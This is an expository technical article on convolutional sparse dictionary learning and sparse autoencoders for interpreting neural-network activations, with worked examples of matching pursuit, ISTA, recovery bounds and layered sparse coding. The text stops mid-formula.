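# Convolutional sparse dictionaries for neural-network activations

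## Activation tensors, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A convolutional sparse dictionary is a learned set of patterns, each of which can occur anywhere in a signal. A weighted sum of a few of these patterns at a time approximates the signal. Signal-processing researchers developed such dictionaries mainly for images and sound. Here the signal is a neural network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and the aim is to break them into parts that a person can understand. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers in that field usually use a simpler, related method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

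### The shape of a layer's output

For one input, a layer produces an array of numbers called its activation tensor, with one or more position axes and one channel axis. Interpretability researchers have closely studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers published in 2014. Given a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, for example, its layer mixed3a outputs a tensor of 28 × 28 × 256 (height, width, channels). Each of the 784 positions has an activation vector of 256 numbers that describes one region of the picture. Image transformers cut the picture into square patches and keep a vector for each patch. The patch vectors in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have 768 channels.

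A language model has a single position axis. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer holds one vector per token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) fed 64 tokens at a time to GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 768 channels. They took activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each transformer layer adds its output, so each passage produced a 64 × 768 tensor. A longer passage adds rows but not channels.

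### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest way to read an activation vector is one channel, or neuron, at a time. A neuron that responded only to dogs would need little further analysis, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

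One explanation is superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has channels. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", that the layer represents by moving its activation vector along a fixed direction. A 768-dimensional space can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If the layer represents more features than that, some of their directions are not perpendicular, and a single channel contributes to many of them.

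*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case of superposition, in which two features, each either on or off, share one channel. The channel's value is the first feature minus the second, so it is 1 when only the first is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when neither is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each is on independently for one input in a hundred, both are on for one input in ten thousand, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Sparse features can therefore share a channel with little loss, provided that the decoder is nonlinear.

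Higher-dimensional spaces have room for more directions that overlap only slightly. The inner product of two directions measures their overlap, and is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. By a classical bound that Shi and colleagues cite, some pair among 8,192 directions in 768 dimensions must overlap by at least 0.034. This very small figure is a geometric limit, and does not show how close any trained network comes to it.

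Whether large networks use superposition is less certain than the arithmetic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks but warned that it was very unclear what would generalise to real ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, because they can have other causes. If two features each have their own channel and the pair is rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, yet the feature directions remain at right angles. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, with a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each with a different correct next word. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training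 favours the mixed neuron even without superposition.

The distinction between rotation and superposition affects how large the dictionary needs to be. A rotated layer requires new axes, but no more than it has channels, whereas superposition requires more directions than channels. The case for very large dictionaries relies on superposition.

### Dictionaries, atoms and codes

Write x for one activation vector with n channels. A dictionary is a matrix D with n rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, a pattern of n numbers. The code z is a list of m weights, mostly zero, such that

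x ≈ Dz.

The vector is roughly a sum of a few atoms, each multiplied by its weight. The aircraft study uses 8,192 atoms for its 768 channels. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on a layer of 512 neurons, and analysed the one with 4,096 in most detail.

When a dictionary has more atoms than channels, many codes give the same x, and the only reason to prefer one is that it has fewer non-zero weights. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it in polynomial time in the worst case, and all practical methods approximate it.

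Gao and colleagues trace sparse coding over oversized dictionaries to Mallat and Zhang in 1993. In 1996 Olshausen and Field learned the dictionary itself from natural images, without labels, and found that its atoms resembled the response patterns of cells in the primary visual cortex. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a transformer in 2021, and in 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed sparse autoencoders as a way to separate features in superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) built on both, and Bricken and colleagues published their own study the same year. Classical methods run a new search for each vector's code. Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder partly because it could process their 8 billion vectors.

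### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE replaces the search with a formula. It has an encoder, which computes the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder first subtracts b, a learned offset common to all vectors. The matrix W then gives each atom a score, and c shifts the scores up or down. The function σ removes most of them. In the basic version it is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones as they are. The decoder adds up the atoms with the weights in z and puts the offset back. Training adjusts W, D, b and c over a large collection of activation vectors so as to lower

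‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z),

where the first term is the squared error, S(z) is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets the balance between them.

An arrangement from Shi and colleagues, with three atoms of length one in a plane, 120° apart, illustrates the formula. The inner product of any two atoms is −½. Suppose W holds the same three directions as D, as in the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues, and b and c are zero. If x is twice the first atom, the scores are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact, even though there are three atoms and only two channels. If x is the sum of the first two atoms, the scores are ½, ½ and −1, so the encoder picks the right atoms but at half their strength. If all three atoms are present equally, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an empty input.

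### How training keeps the code sparse

The early SAEs used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The number of non-zero weights would be a more natural penalty, but they did not use it because, as Barez and colleagues explain, it is useless for training by gradients, since a tiny change in a weight almost never changes the count. The L1 penalty can fall without the weights becoming any sparser. Halving every weight and doubling the length of every atom halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction the same. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each atom at one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each weight in the penalty by the length of its atom.

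A second defect, shrinkage, is harder to remove. Suppose a vector is exactly 3 times a single atom of length one. The loss for a weight z is (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the weight is 2.5, so the reconstruction is a sixth too short even though the right atom was available. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in trained SAEs by fixing which atoms were active and solving again for the weights with the lowest reconstruction error. In the SAEs with an L1 penalty, the weights rose on average, as expected if the penalty had been pushing them down.

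Their own remedy was TopK, taken from Makhzani and Frey (2013). The encoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, scores of 0.2, 3.1, 0.9 and 2.4 become 0, 3.1, 0 and 2.4. The loss needs no sparsity term, so nothing pulls the surviving weights towards zero, and the experimenter sets the sparsity directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. In the refitting test, TopK weights did not tend to rise. Refitting closed only part of the gap in error between L1 and TopK SAEs, so shrinkage cannot have been the only problem with L1.

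TopK gives every vector exactly k atoms, whether the vector holds much information or hardly any. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to the batch instead, which is the group of vectors that the SAE processes in one training step. For a batch of N vectors, BatchTopK keeps the N × k largest scores. For example, if k = 2 and a batch has two vectors, one with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0.1 and the other with 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first vector gets three atoms and the second gets one.

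After training, the code for a vector should not depend on the other vectors in its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the selection with a fixed threshold, the smallest surviving score averaged over a number of batches. They found some vectors with a single active atom and others with more than 80. At the same average sparsity, they measured lower error than with TopK on both GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this method to train all its SAEs.

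In large dictionaries, some atoms also stop being active early in training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's atoms could become dead in this way without precautions. They initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and added a small extra loss that trains dead atoms to model the remaining error. With both measures, 7% of the 16 million atoms in their largest SAE were dead.

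### Two numbers for judging a code

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in the code, per position unless stated otherwise. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the error of the reconstruction with the error of always guessing the average vector x̄:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

with both sums over a large sample of vectors. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the constant guess scores 0. Many papers, that of Gao and colleagues among them, report the fraction on the right as normalised error, and then FVE is one minus that figure.

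Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, which is less than one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

It is easy to improve either L0 or FVE by worsening the other, so comparisons hold one fixed and measure the other. A dictionary can also score well on both without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate atom for every possible vector, which would give an L0 of 1 with no error.

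### Convolution, and atoms of extent one

Convolution here means placing copies of the same pattern at several positions and adding them up. The code specifies where each copy starts and how strong it is. For example, for a signal with seven positions and one channel, the code might specify one copy of the pattern (1, 2, 1) with strength 1 starting at position 2, and another with strength 3 starting at position 4.

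| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First copy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The copies overlap at position 4, where their values add. Two non-zero entries in the code produce five non-zero values in the signal. The operation is the same for an activation tensor, except that each number in the pattern becomes a vector over the channels. For images, the patterns also have a height and a width.

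The number of neighbouring positions that an atom covers is its extent. A standard SAE applies one matrix D at every position p of the tensor,

x̂ₚ = Dzₚ + b,

so its atoms may occur anywhere, as in any convolutional dictionary, and each covers a single position. It is a convolutional dictionary of extent one. Had the signal in the table come from such a dictionary, the code would have needed five non-zero entries instead of two.

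Standard SAE training does not use the spatial arrangement of activation vectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) draws vectors from ten positions in each image and shuffles them before training. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) keeps the ten longest vectors from each image and encodes each with 32 atoms. Neither choice removes spatial information that the SAE could have used, because its loss is a sum over separate vectors. BatchTopK does link the vectors in a batch by limiting their total number of active atoms, but it ignores which vectors were neighbours. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the assumption behind the summed loss, which is that the codes of different samples are independent draws from one distribution.

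Neighbouring positions in a picture or a sentence are seldom independent. An edge runs through several grid cells, and a name may take three tokens. At 32 atoms per position, a 28 × 28 grid takes 25,088 code entries, and an edge that crosses ten cells is recorded as ten separate events. An atom that covers several positions could in principle record the edge once. Using such atoms may also affect how closely the sum fits the activations, how much computation the code requires, and how easy the atoms are to understand.

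## The convolutional dictionary model, worked through

An atom that covers several positions is a small array instead of a single column of a matrix. Let X be an activation tensor with one position axis and n channels, and let X(p) be its vector at position p. Each atom Dⱼ consists of k vectors, Dⱼ(0) to Dⱼ(k − 1), where k is now the extent, and each of these vectors has all n channels. Each atom also has a code map Zⱼ, which holds one number per position, mostly zero. The model is

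X ≈ Σⱼ Dⱼ ∗ Zⱼ,

where ∗ stands for convolution along the position axis. For a single position this means

X(p) ≈ Σⱼ Σₛ Zⱼ(p − s) Dⱼ(s),

with s running from 0 to k − 1. A non-zero entry Zⱼ(p) places a copy of atom j on positions p to p + k − 1, so the vector at p depends on the code at p and at the k − 1 positions before it. When k is 1, the inner sum has a single term and the formula is the SAE decoder without its offset.

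The code maps have no channel axis, so one entry switches on a pattern in all channels at once. Dupré La Tour, Moreau and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate Convolutional Sparse Coding for Electromagnetic Brain Signals*, used this form for 204-channel magnetic recordings of the brain. They knew of only one earlier treatment of the multi-channel case, which was for three-channel images. Activation tensors with hundreds of channels are therefore unusual for this literature. Sharing the code across channels may help with such tensors. *On the Reconstruction Risk of Convolutional Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2017) left multi-channel data as an open question, but suggested that the statistical error should fall as channels are added if all of them help to locate the same events.

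The model is an ordinary dictionary if we treat the whole tensor as one long vector and count each atom at each position as a separate column. A 64-token passage from GPT-2 small is then a vector of 49,152 numbers. An unrestricted dictionary for such vectors would have to learn a separate atom for each position where a pattern can occur. *Weakly-supervised Dictionary Learning* (2018) points out that the convolutional form removes the need for these extra atoms.

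### The objective

Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg (2017), in *Convolutional Dictionary Learning*, give the usual training problem, which is to choose atoms and codes that minimise

½‖X − Σⱼ Dⱼ ∗ Zⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Zⱼ‖₁, subject to ‖Dⱼ‖ = 1,

added up over all training tensors. The two terms are the squared error and the L1 penalty familiar from SAEs. The length ‖Dⱼ‖ takes in every position and channel of the atom. Fixing it at one rules out the rescaling that the L1 penalty would otherwise reward. Some researchers require only that the length be at most one, and Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg report that the choice makes no significant difference in practice.

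An SAE learns an encoder that computes the code, whereas here we solve for the code entries directly. When the atoms are fixed, the problem is convex in the code, so a descent method reaches the global minimum. The problem is also convex in the atoms when the codes are fixed, but it is not convex in both together. Training therefore alternates between computing the codes for the current atoms and improving the atoms for those codes, and different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

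### Matching pursuit on a small example

This example uses a signal with five positions and two channels, and two atoms, each spanning two positions. Atom A is (1, 0) followed by (0, 1). Atom B is (1, 0) followed by (1, 0). Both have a squared length of 2, which keeps the numbers whole. Dividing the atoms by √2 would give them unit length and change nothing else important.

Suppose A occurs at position 2 with weight 3, and B at position 3 with weight 1. A adds (3, 0) at position 2 and (0, 3) at position 3, while B adds (1, 0) at positions 3 and 4. Positions 2 to 4 therefore hold (3, 0), (1, 3) and (1, 0), and the other two hold (0, 0). The task is to recover the two entries from these numbers.

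Matching pursuit is a greedy algorithm, which means that it makes the best single choice at each step and never revises it. Szlam, Kavukcuoglu and LeCun (2010), in *Convolutional Matching Pursuit and Dictionary Training*, adapted it to convolutional dictionaries:

1. Set the residual equal to the signal, and the code to zero.
2. Score every atom at every position by its inner product with the residual.
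3. Pick the copy with the largest score, ignoring sign, and add to its code entry the score divided by the atom's squared length.
4. Subtract that copy, with its weight, from the residual, and return to step 2 until the code has the chosen number of entries.

| Starting position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A, first round | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of B, first round | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
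| Score of A, second round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of B, second round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first round the highest score is 6, for A at position 2, so its weight is 6/2 = 3. Subtracting 3A leaves (1, 0) at positions 3 and 4. The highest score is now 2, for B at position 3, so its weight is 1. Subtracting B leaves nothing, so the code has two entries. Single-channel atoms of extent one would need four entries, one for each non-zero number in the signal. A position-wise dictionary containing the direction (1, 3) would need three, but it would need a different direction if the ratio of the two weights changed.

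The first-round scores alone would have been misleading. B does not occur at position 1 or 2, but it scores 3 and 4 there because A overlaps with the copies of B at those positions. At position 3, where B does occur, it scores only 2. A rule that kept the two largest scores would have chosen A and B at position 2.

After each choice, only the scores of copies that overlap with the chosen one can change. The change depends on the inner product of the two copies, which is determined by their atoms and the distance between them, so Szlam and colleagues store these inner products once and look them up. They learned eight atoms of 16 × 16 pixels from 400 photographs of faces, and show a face of 64 × 64 pixels rebuilt from 40 code entries.

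Plain matching pursuit can need more steps when the true atoms overlap. Suppose B occurs at positions 1 and 2, each time with weight 1, so the first channel holds 1, 2, 1. Both copies score 3. The algorithm gives the copy it picks first a weight of 1.5, because that copy also fits part of the other one. A second step still leaves a nonzero residual. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) recomputes all the weights chosen so far after every step, so it finds the correct weights, 1 and 1, after two steps.

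### Iterative soft thresholding

The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimises the L1 objective for fixed atoms. It adjusts all code entries together instead of adding one at a time. Each step scores every atom at every position against the current residual, adds a fraction t of the score to the code entry, and then applies soft thresholding,

S(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − tλ, 0).

This moves every entry towards zero by tλ and removes those that are smaller than that. If t is small enough, the code converges to the minimum. On the example, with λ = 1 and t = 1/6, ISTA produces these weights:

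| Step | A at 2 | B at 1 | B at 2 | B at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 2.41 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The first step does what a basic SAE encoder does when its matrix W holds the same directions as the dictionary. It leaves two false entries, one of them three times as large as the true entry for B. Over the later steps, the true atoms account for more of the signal and the false entries fade. A learned encoder has to achieve a similar result without repeated steps.

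The weights converge to 2.5 and 0.5 instead of 3 and 1. The weaker atom, B, loses half its weight, while A loses only a sixth. Gao and colleagues found the same shrinkage in SAEs with an L1 penalty. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Papyan, Romano and Elad, 2016) describes the usual correction, debiasing, which refits the weights of the selected atoms, as Gao and colleagues did in their test. In this example, debiasing restores the weights to 3 and 1.

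Fifty steps is a lot for two entries. FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, speeds up ISTA by taking each step from a point extrapolated from the last two codes. Coordinate descent changes one entry at a time, setting it to its best value given the others. For a positive entry, that value is its score minus λ, all divided by the atom's squared length. In the example, coordinate descent can reach the minimum in two updates by setting A at position 2 to (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 and then B at position 3 to (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Finding the most useful entry to change requires searching the whole signal, so Dupré La Tour and colleagues divide long signals, such as their recordings of 134,700 time steps, into segments and search one segment at a time. The method was fastest when λ was large, because a sparse code needs few updates.

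Many other solvers work in the Fourier domain, where convolution becomes multiplication and one huge system of equations separates into a small one for each frequency. They usually combine this with ADMM, a method that keeps two copies of the code, one fitted to the signal and one made sparse by soft thresholding, and gradually forces them to agree. Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg considered this the best approach for computing codes. With one channel, each small system has a simple structure that allows a fast exact solution. When n channels share a code, the part of each system that comes from the atoms can have a rank of up to n, and the speed advantage shrinks. Dupré La Tour and colleagues had to limit their comparison with a multi-channel ADMM solver to five channels because it was slow on such long signals. More recent work on solvers includes *Efficient Chambolle-Pock based algorithms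 for Convoltional sparse representation* (2025).

### Updating the atoms

With the codes fixed, finding better atoms is a least-squares problem. Szlam and colleagues update one atom at a time, in the style of K-SVD, a standard method for learning dictionaries. They collect the patches wherever the atom is active, remove the other atoms' contributions, and replace the atom with the first principal component of what remains. Alternating between updating the codes and the atoms was not guaranteed to converge or even lower the error, but it produced good filters from images and sound.

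Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg found this half of the problem more computationally demanding. A solver can compute the code for each training tensor separately, but the atoms must fit all the tensors at once. Dupré La Tour and colleagues save time by first computing how the codes correlate with the signal and with one another. They store the results in small tables, so the time needed for each later adjustment to the atoms doesn't depend on the length of the recordings.

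The starting atoms matter too. If λ exceeds the highest initial score, which is 6 in the example, the whole code is zero and the atoms can't be updated. Random atoms get low scores on real signals, and the problem grows with the number of channels. On the 204-channel recordings, the largest usable λ at the start could be as low as a twentieth of its later value. Dupré La Tour and colleagues therefore used random pieces of the signal as the starting atoms.

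### When a code is recoverable

Pursuit recovered the right code in the example. The standard guarantees that it will do so in general depend on the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atom copies of unit length. In a convolutional dictionary, the two copies can be shifts of the same atom. In the example, A and B have an inner product of ½ when they start at the same position, and so do B and a copy of B one position later. No pair has a larger absolute inner product, so μ = ½.

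In an ordinary dictionary, a code with fewer than

½(1 + 1/μ)

non-zero entries is the sparsest possible one for its signal. If the signal contains no noise, OMP will find it. So will basis pursuit, which picks the exact code with the smallest L1 norm. For convolutional dictionaries this result is nearly useless, because the limit applies to the entire signal however long it is. Papyan, Romano and colleagues, in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning via Sparse Representations*, give the case of two single-channel atoms of length 200. Their coherence is at least 0.035, and the corresponding theorem for noisy signals covers at most seven non-zero entries, whether the signal has a thousand positions or a million.

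Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, replaced the total with a local count, the largest number of atom copies that touch any one window of k positions. They proved that if a code's local count is below the same limit, ½(1 + 1/μ), then every other code for the signal has a higher local count, and both OMP and basis pursuit recover that code. The permitted total therefore grows with the length of the signal. They state the result for a single channel, but the argument depends only on the inner products between copies, so it also holds for many channels. Papyan, Romano and colleagues report a version for noisy signals with ⅓ in place of ½. Under its conditions, basis pursuit selects no false atoms and finds every entry larger than 7.5 times the noise in the noisiest window.

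In the example, the limit is ½(1 + 2) = 1.5. Both atoms touch the window of positions 2 and 3, so the local count is 2 and the guarantee does not apply, even though pursuit succeeds. A finer condition by Papyan, Sulam and Elad, which uses a separate coherence for each shift, does not cover the example either.

The bound is strict here partly because the same atom positions can fail with different weights. If the atoms stay in the same places but both have a weight of 1, the signal becomes (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0), and three copies tie with a score of 2: A at position 2, B at position 3, and a false copy of B at position 2. If the algorithm picks the false copy, it can no longer finish in two steps. With weights of 3 and 1 there was no tie. Since the bound does not depend on the weights, it has to exclude every code with two atoms in a window to exclude the few that fail.

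Typical codes can be recovered with many more non-zero entries than the worst-case bound allows. Papyan and colleagues built two atoms of length 64 with a coherence of 0.09, so the guarantee held for up to six atoms per window. They then drew random codes for signals of length 640, 500 for each total number of non-zero entries, and tried to recover them. They found that both algorithms still succeeded with well over six atoms per window, and they describe the bound as far from tight.

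For network activations, the gap is likely to be wide. Even if 8,192 directions in 768 dimensions reached the minimum overlap of 0.034, the guarantee would cover at most 15 active atoms per position, whereas the SAEs of InceptionV1 described earlier use 32 and those of Claude 3 Sonnet use hundreds. Exceeding the bound is therefore not evidence that a code is wrong. The theorems also assume that the signal is a sparse sum of known atoms, which is the hypothesis being tested for activations, so meeting the bound would not show that a code is right.

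### What the objective leaves undetermined

Even a perfect fit does not determine the atoms uniquely. The unit-length condition fixes their scale but not their sign, since flipping the signs of both an atom and its code map leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Requiring non-negative codes, as Dupré La Tour and colleagues do, fixes the sign, but a pattern that occurs with both signs then needs two atoms.

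Convolutional dictionaries also have a shift ambiguity that position-wise dictionaries do not. Suppose the extent is three but the pattern fills only two positions. The atom can be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0), or it can be (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) with every code entry one position earlier. Both versions give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, so a code entry at token 5 may refer to a pattern that begins at token 6. Anyone who compares atoms from two training runs has to try different alignments, or the same pattern may look like two unrelated ones.

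Several short atoms can also replace one long one. Atom A at position 2 with weight 3 gives the same reconstruction as the direction (1, 0) at position 2 and the direction (0, 1) at position 3, each with weight 3. Only the sparsity term differs. With atoms of unit norm, the L1 penalty is 3√2 ≈ 4.2 for the long atom and 6 for the two short ones, so training will tend to keep the long one if the dictionary has room for it. If the directions often occur apart, the short atoms may be a better use of a limited dictionary. A long atom shows that its parts tend to occur together in the data, but not that the network treats them as a unit.

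The edges of the tensor require a choice as well, because an atom that starts near the end would run past it. Dupré La Tour and colleagues allow only starting positions where the whole atom fits. On a 28 × 28 grid, a 3 × 3 atom has 26 × 26 = 676 such positions. Only one of them covers a given corner cell, while nine cover a cell in the middle, so the model is less flexible at the edges. Papyan and colleagues instead join the end of the signal to its beginning. That makes all positions equivalent and suits Fourier methods, but on text it would let one atom cover both the last token and the first. A third option is to pad the tensor and use a mask to exclude the padding from the squared error. Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg compare several algorithms for this masked problem.

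### Full and rank-one atoms

The atoms so far have been full, meaning their direction in channel space can change freely from one position to the next. A rank-one atom has a single channel direction u and a profile v over positions, and its vector at offset s is v(s)u. B is rank-one, with direction (1, 0) and profile (1, 1). A points along the first channel and then along the second, so a dictionary of rank-one atoms would need two entries for A, making three entries for the whole example instead of two.

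Dupré La Tour and colleagues chose rank-one atoms for a physical reason. By Maxwell's equations, a current source in the brain affects all the sensors at once, in proportions that depend on its location. The vector u therefore maps the source over the scalp, and v is its waveform. The restriction also helps separate overlapping sources, since a sum of two rank-one patterns generally has a higher rank. In tests on synthetic data, the rank-one model handled strong noise better than single-channel models. From real recordings, it recovered biological artefacts and a non-sinusoidal brain rhythm whose map suggests a source in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch.

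Rank-one atoms also make some calculations much faster. The time needed to compute the first set of scores is proportional to the extent times the number of channels for full atoms, but to their sum for rank-one atoms. With an extent of 128 time steps and 204 channels, the product is 26,112 and the sum is 332.

A trained network has no equivalent of Maxwell's equations. A rank-one atom could describe a direction that stays active over several tokens and slowly fades, but not a pattern in which the first token of a name has one direction and the second token another. Which of the two is more common has to be measured, and may differ between layers.

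### Low-rank codes

When the data have several position axes, the code can have a simple structure too. For images, each code map Zⱼ is a matrix, and for video it is a three-way array over height, width and time. Humbert, Audiffren and colleagues (2019), in *Multivariate Convolutional Sparse Coding with Low Rank Tensor*, require each map to be a sum of at most R terms, each a product of one profile per axis. They call this Kruskal convolutional sparse coding, after the mathematician whose notation they use for such sums. On a 28 × 28 grid, a rank-one map is the product of a row profile and a column profile, so it takes 56 numbers to describe instead of 784.

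How well this description fits depends on where the atoms occur. A pattern that repeats in ten cells along a vertical line gives a map of rank one, while the same pattern along a diagonal of ten cells gives an equally sparse map of rank ten. Low rank is thus a different assumption from sparsity, and the two can conflict.

The restriction also makes the code harder to compute, since the problem is no longer convex even when the atoms are fixed. The algorithm has to update the profiles for one axis at a time while holding the others constant. The restriction also introduces a scale ambiguity, because doubling one profile and halving another leaves the product unchanged. An extra penalty on the size of the profiles removes this ambiguity. In return, each axis can have its own degree of sparsity.

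Humbert, Oudre and colleagues (2020), in *Tensor Convolutional Sparse Coding with Low-Rank activations, an application to EEG analysis*, first tested the model on synthetic 128 × 128 × 128 arrays with known atoms and codes of rank at most two. With R = 1, the algorithm failed to recover the codes. With R = 2, it was more accurate than two solvers without the rank restriction, especially under strong noise. With R = 3 or 4, it was only slightly less accurate than with R = 2. The codes were low-rank by construction, so these results show how much the restriction helps when its assumption holds.

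They then analysed electroencephalograms (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from patients recovering consciousness after general anaesthesia. They converted the signals from 32 electrodes into an array of 32 electrodes × 82 frequencies × 490 time steps, and treated all three as position axes. An unrestricted code map for one atom would have about 1.29 million entries, but with R = 3 it takes 1,812 numbers. They learned four atoms, each of which covered one electrode, 15 frequencies and about eight seconds.

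Two of the atoms corresponded to alpha and delta waves, which are typical of propofol anaesthesia, and they weakened as the patients regained consciousness, consistent with earlier work. A third covered a broad range of frequencies, mostly at one electrode, and appeared to represent bursts of noise, so removing its contribution cleaned the signal. The fourth changed from run to run and had no evident meaning. The electrode profiles also revealed three faulty sensors. The model filled in their signals from the other sensors, but the faulty ones had no clean recordings to check the results against.

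## Reading a convolutional network as layered sparse coding

In the example with atoms A and B, the code is itself a small tensor with one channel for each atom, so it may contain patterns that a second dictionary could describe. In 2016, Papyan and colleagues built a model of signals on this idea and used it to explain what a convolutional neural network (CNN) computes. They interpret each layer as performing one crude step of sparse coding on the output of the layer below.

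### Atoms made of atoms

Let D₁ now stand for a whole dictionary, and D₁Z₁ for the sum of all the atom copies that the code Z₁ places. The layered model is

X = D₁Z₁, Z₁ = D₂Z₂, Z₂ = D₃Z₃, …

with every code sparse. The atoms of D₂ have one channel for each atom of D₁.

In the example, Z₁ contains A at position 2 with weight 3 and B at position 3 with weight 1. If this combination is common, D₂ can include an atom C, which is (3, 0) followed by (0, 1). The two channels now stand for A and B. A single entry in Z₂, with weight 1 at position 2, then describes the whole signal. In the original channels, C is the pattern (3, 0), (1, 3), (1, 0), which covers three positions instead of two. Papyan and colleagues call such compound patterns molecules.

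The model requires Z₁ to be sparse and also to be a sum of a few atoms from D₂. If we pick a sparse code for the deepest layer and multiply it by one arbitrary dictionary after another, the codes usually become denser on the way to the signal. To make signals that fit the model, Papyan and colleagues had to design atoms that were mostly zeros and let them start only at every sixth position.

### From a sparsity penalty to ReLU

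The link to neural networks comes from the simplest way of estimating a code. Score every atom at every position, and then look for a non-negative code that stays close to the scores but pays an L1 penalty. For one score s, this means choosing z ≥ 0 to minimise

½(z − s)² + βz.

If s is greater than β, the minimum is at z = s − β. Otherwise it is at z = 0. The solution is therefore

z = max(s − β, 0) = ReLU(s − β).

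A convolutional layer takes the inner product of each filter with each window of its input, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. If the filters are the atoms and the bias is −β, this is the same calculation. Two layers give

Z₂ ≈ ReLU(D₂ᵀ ReLU(D₁ᵀX − β₁) − β₂),

where Dᵀ means scoring every atom at every position. This is the forward pass of a two-layer CNN. Papyan and colleagues call the procedure layered thresholding.

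The biases have to be zero or negative, since a positive bias would correspond to a penalty that rewards larger weights.

Thresholding compares the code with the scores instead of comparing the reconstruction with the signal. The two comparisons are equivalent only if all the atom copies are at right angles to one another. When copies overlap, a layer can select the wrong ones. In the first round of matching pursuit, the example signal gave scores of 0, 6, 1, 1 for A and 3, 4, 2, 1 for B. With a bias of −2.5, A keeps its correct entry at position 2, but B has false entries at positions 1 and 2 and loses its true one at position 3. No other bias would select only B's true entry, because both false entries score higher. Such errors do not always spread to the next layer. If we pass this output to the second layer, C scores 10.5 at position 2, close to the correct value of 10, and at most 1.5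 elsewhere, so a suitable bias still selects the right entry.

### What the theorems guarantee

The local count at a layer is the number of atom copies touching one window. Papyan and colleagues prove that if a signal has a set of codes whose local count at every layer is below ½(1 + 1/μ) for that layer's dictionary, no other set of codes within these limits can produce the signal. A forward pass may still not find these codes.

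For thresholding to select the right atoms, the local count s must satisfy a stricter condition,

s < ½(1 + m/(μM)) − ε/(μM),

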